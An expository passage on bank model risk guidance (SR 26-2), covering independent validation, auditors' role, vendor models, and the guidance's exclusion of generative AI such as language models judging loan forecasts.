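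Independent reviewers can also know less about a model than its developers do, and may need weeks to find shortcuts that the developers know they took. The problem is worse for models that a bank buys, because the vendor may not disclose the code or the data. The guidance still calls for the bank to validate such a model and to keep comparing its output with real outcomes.

To limit the number of checks, the guidance gives each one a different purpose. Validators check whether the model works. A bank's internal auditors, when involved, check whether validation is rigorous and whether the bank follows its own policies. They generally don't repeat the validators' work, which keeps the extra check manageable. But auditors who only confirm that a validation followed the rules could approve one that missed a serious fault.

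A meta-model that estimates the reliability of loan forecasts would normally count as a model under the guidance, since it uses statistics to turn data into estimates. The guidance excludes generative AI, so it would not cover a language model that judges the same forecasts, and banks have to choose their own controls for it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned on 9 July.
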